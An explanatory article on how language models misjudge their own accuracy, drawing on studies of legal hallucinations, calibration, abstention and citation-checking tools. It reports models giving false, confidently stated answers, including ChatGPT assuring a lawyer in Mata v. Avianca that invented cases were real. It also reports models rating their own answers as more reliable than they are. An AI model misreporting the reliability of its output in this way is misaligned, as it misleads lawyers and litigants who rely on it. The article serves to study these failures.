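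On very hard problems, overconfidence can still be extreme. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, almost all of it due to overconfidence.

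How the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. A list of problems with forecasts of at least 50% will include many whose chances the model overestimated and few whose chances it underestimated. The model was also forecasting work it had not yet done, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. The model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues report an AUROC (the measure of discrimination) of 0.714. Rescaling suits this kind of error because the order of the scores is informative and only their level is badly wrong, but nine successes are too few to fit a formula reliably.

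None of these tests covered case law, and all of them measured confidence by what the models stated. They do not show whether a current model would still name the wrong justice ten times in a row.

### Training after the first stage

Work on how models are trained comes closer to answering that, because some of it measures repetition. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models (models trained only to predict text) with their further-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions. It measured confidence by token probability and counted wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95.

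After further training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors. In Mistral-Nemo-12B they rose from 56 to 560, while total wrong answers rose by only about a quarter. Its ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264. The chat format of the prompts accounted for part of the increase. When three of the further-trained models received the same plain prompts as the base models, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

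When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68.4% of the errors in the further-trained models recurred as the same false answer. A measure of disagreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in the base models (AUROC 0.78) but hardly at all in the further-trained ones (0.51). This counts against using agreement among samples as a warning sign, at least in models of this size (7 to 14 billion parameters). The Llama 2 model in the legal study was a 13-billion-parameter chat version.

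Two papers suggest that further training can worsen a base model's calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which also measured confidence by sampling, found that base models were remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions, but that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and step-by-step reasoning both broke this calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the base version was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded. Further training is therefore a plausible cause of Llama 2's poor results on legal questions, but *Large Legal Fictions* did not test the base version.

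Researchers have proposed several explanations for the damage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used to score answers in training often give confident ones higher scores, whether or not they are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better choice. Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to a common method that trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The standard version keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers' probabilities, even when the model has no knowledge to justify one. When they capped the gap in Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

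The damage also seems reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct example answers restored the calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded. Another method uses the base model's confidence to correct that of the further-trained version, so it needs no questions with known answers. But it requires access to the base model, which companies that sell closed models seldom provide, so a law firm using a closed model would usually still have to collect its own questions with known answers.

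## Self-assessment: whether a model can be trusted to flag its own errors

Dahl and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. Users could learn to trust its high-confidence answers and doubt the rest, and developers could train it to withhold its low-confidence answers.

Both arguments depend on more than good calibration. The argument about users holds only if they can see a model's confidence and will act on it. The argument about developers holds only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and if a model can learn to withhold the wrong ones without withholding too many right ones.

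### What a user can see

In the 2024 tests, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy to some extent, at least between different kinds of question. The study measured confidence by sampling agreement, which compares eleven answers to the same question. A lawyer using a chatbot sees only one answer, so they could not have seen how confident the model was. The name "Joseph Story" looks the same whether the model would repeat it ten times out of ten or only three.

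A user could ask the same question again, but each repetition needs a new conversation. Within one conversation, the earlier answer becomes part of the prompt, so the next answer is not an independent sample.

Asking the model to rate its own confidence is easier. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested this on 60 short problems, mostly in Indian contract law. The study used three chatbots through their consumer apps and asked each for a verdict, the statute supporting it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

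| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

A user who ignored every verdict with a confidence score below 9 would have avoided three of ChatGPT's errors, five of Perplexity's and none of Meta AI's. John and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have raised the scores, because it told the chatbots to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict. They don't report how many right answers scored 9 or 10, so the results don't show how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

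One problem had no settled answer because it depended on whether a 2018 amendment applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, then recalled that ruling in 2024. A good answer would have mentioned the uncertainty, but Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave its confidence as 10.

The same paper includes a survey of 380 Indian law students that bears on whether users act on confidence. The survey covered the students' habits and didn't test whether they notice errors, despite the paper's title. Just over half said they only "sometimes" checked an AI tool's answers. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Being misled may have made them more careful, but students who check more may also find more fabrications.

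### Withholding inconsistent answers

Developers can sample a model as many times as they are willing to pay for. A developer could draw the study's ten extra samples for every question and withhold any answer that fewer than five of those samples matched.

This rule would have caught nearly all of the citations PaLM 2 invented for Court of Appeals cases. But when Llama 2 was given examples in the prompt and denied that real Supreme Court cases exist, the rule would have caught almost none of those errors.

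GPT-4's answers about who wrote Supreme Court opinions fall in between. Without examples in the prompt, about 20% were right, and sampling agreement averaged roughly 0.64 if the calibration error was all overconfidence. The rule withholds only answers with an agreement of 0.4 or less, so at least 40% of the answers must have passed for the average to reach 0.64. Even if every right answer passed, at least about half of the answers that passed would have been wrong. A stricter cutoff might do better, but it would also discard more right answers, and the published averages don't show how many.

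*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) provides more direct evidence on one of the open-ended questions, which asks for the central holding of a case. It checked 300 of the holdings that models had produced for the 2024 study against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The 2024 study had labeled 115 of them as sound because the model's two answers did not contradict each other. Only 42 of the 300 were right, so at least 73 of the 115 (63%) were wrong. Agreement between two answers is a weaker test than agreement among eleven, but this failure rate is high for the question that matters most in legal research.

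### Why models seldom decline to answer

A model can also decline without a filter, as GPT-4 sometimes did. The table shows how it responded to requests for a citation when the prompt contained no examples. Dahl and colleagues report the first two columns, and subtraction gives the third.

| Court level | Declined | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 9.5% | 62.1% | 28.4% |
| Courts of Appeals | 25.3% | 72.7% | 2.0% |
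| District Courts | 38.6% | 61.0% | 0.4% |

GPT-4 declined to answer more often where its answers were less accurate, which is a sign of some useful self-assessment, but it still declined far too rarely. When it gave a citation for a District Court case, the citation was wrong more than 99% of the time. When asked who wrote an opinion, it declined at most 0.5% of the time at any court level, although 80% to 95% of its answers were wrong.

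Abstention also depended heavily on the form of the prompt. GPT-3.5 almost always refused to quote lower-court opinions, but it stopped refusing once the prompt included three worked examples, and practically every quotation it then gave was false. The examples probably just indicated that the expected response was a quotation, since they added no information about the cases in question.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation that covers both how models learn and how developers test them. A model can only memorize facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday or, by extension, the author of a minor judicial opinion. If a fifth of such facts appear just once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

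Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing because an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

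The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with a 20% chance of being right should abstain.

The proposal removes the incentive to guess, but a model still needs a good estimate of p to follow the rule. Suppose the threshold is 50%, so that an error loses one point, and GPT-4 uses its average agreement of 0.64 on the authorship question as p. By that estimate, it would gain 0.28 points per answer, but it would actually lose about 0.6. In the 2025 Stanford Legal podcast episode *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment*, Mirac Suzgun, who co-wrote the 2024 study, said that models were learning to decline to answer but still had a long way to go, especially in law.

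### Asking whether a case is real

A lawyer who doubts a citation may ask the chatbot whether the case exists. The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline, had used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several cases. According to the court's order, Schwartz asked whether one of them, *Varghese*, was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the other cases were real too. The court fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

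The 2024 study tested almost the same question by asking each model whether made-up cases with plausible names and citations, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, were real. Dahl and colleagues published results for three models in January 2024 and added GPT-4 in March. Each cell below lists figures for the Supreme Court, the Courts of Appeals and the District Courts, in that order, and all the prompts were given without examples.

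| Model | Invented cases accepted as real | Real cases denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0%, 3%, 7% | 20%, 24%, 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66%, 80%, 97% | under 1% at each level |
| PaLM 2 | 17%, 67%, 71% | 5%, 3%, 2% |
| Llama 2 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 30%, 16%, 24% |

When asked whether District Court cases existed, GPT-3.5 said "yes" to nearly all of them, real or invented, so its answers were worthless. In the table, GPT-4 and Llama 2 accepted most of the real cases and almost none of the invented ones. This doesn't support Dahl and colleagues' description of the two models as having the opposite bias and preferring to deny that any case exists. Llama 2 denied every real case only when the prompt included three examples. The last example was an invented case with the answer "No", which Llama 2 may have copied.

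Asking the model whether a case was real was therefore more useful with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. On an even mix of real and invented Court of Appeals cases, a "yes" from GPT-4 would have been right about 96% of the time, compared with about 56% for GPT-3.5.

Schwartz's situation was harder than this test, however. The researchers wrote the invented cases, whereas ChatGPT had produced *Varghese*, and a model is likely to rate its own inventions as plausible. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT to check an answer it had already given.

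*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured the effect of that second difference. The researchers showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, once as the model's own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points when measured as the probability of the model replying "true", 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "very high". For GPT-5.2 the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

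The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the model had not chosen most of them. The effect seems to come from who appears to have given the answer, which suggests a simple remedy of presenting it as the user's. This improved calibration but did not fix it. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's, and still between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

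The researchers did not test the remedy on legal citations, but a lawyer could apply it by pasting a citation into a new conversation. The fake-case test worked the same way, because the user supplied the case names, and GPT-3.5 still accepted most of them.

Another option is to ask a different model. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve draft briefs, ran the results through other AI systems to check for errors, and filed the briefs without reading them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. A California appeals court fined the lawyer $10,000.

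### Checking against outside evidence

Many legal research tools now use retrieval, which means they search a database first and give the model the documents they find, so it no longer has to rely on memory alone. Some vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters by having people read the answers and check the sources. Daniel Ho, who worked on both that study and the 2024 one, told Stanford Legal that between a fifth and a third of the responses contained hallucinations.

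A real citation can still support a false statement. When the researchers asked one tool for cases by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge from a joke among lawyers, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, which is a real case but not one he wrote. Another tool seemed to base passages on overruled cases and then remove the citations to them, so the reader could not tell where the passages came from. Perplexity also searches the web before it answers, but it got 14 of the 60 Indian law problems wrong. In one answer it invented a seven-day period where the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

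Retrieval helps a model write an answer, while a citation-checking agent looks up each case, quotation and claim in a finished text. Liu and colleagues built such an agent and tested it on 390 excerpts, most of them from real appellate briefs into which they had inserted errors. They also had the same models judge the excerpts without looking anything up, providing a rare direct comparison between the models' memory and outside evidence.

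| GPT-5 | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without lookups | 63.1% | 42.9% |
| With lookups | 82.8% | 47.6% |

Lookups helped GPT-5 find many more of the errors, and the agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. Still, more than half of its flags were false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable to a law clerk who would otherwise check every citation, but the flags would be a poor basis for accusing someone of inventing a case.

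The agent was weakest on page references, finding only 18.2% of the wrong ones. The official page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases, so a more capable model would not solve this problem. Gaps in the free database CourtListener also led models to flag correct citations as false. Of 129 correct citations missing from it, GPT-5 flagged 24.0% and Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, flagged 65.9%.

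Citations from language models still need checking. Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the citations. The share of false citations was about 25% for the GPT-3.5 versions, 1.2% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

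### People without lawyers

Dahl and colleagues think the risks are greatest for people who represent themselves in court, who could also benefit most from cheap legal help. These litigants are more likely to need information about lower courts, where error rates were higher. They may not know how much to trust an answer and may start from a mistaken idea of the law.

"Large Legal Fictions" tested whether models accept false premises by asking them what a judge had argued in a dissent the judge never wrote, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case it never overruled. PaLM 2 accepted the false premise 99% of the time, GPT-4 69% and GPT-3.5 52%. Llama 2 accepted it only 2% of the time, but often because it wrongly claimed that a real case or justice did not exist. GPT-4 had rejected nearly all of the invented cases when asked whether they were real, but users have no reason to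 ask that if they don't suspect a mistake.

Education could help, depending on what it covers. Ho told Stanford Legal that bar associations have mostly offered general training on how AI works, which is inadequate because each tool fails in its own way. A lawyer who understands machine learning still wouldn't know that a particular tool removes citations to overruled cases. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts expand their self-help materials for people without lawyers to explain the risks of AI and how to verify a citation.

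Such guidance is only useful to people who can look cases up. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, the federal courts' system charges by the page, and CourtListener is incomplete and doesn't show whether a case is still good law. In Canada, the free public database CanLII covers courts across the country, so a tribunal there could reasonably tell a litigant in 2025 that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".
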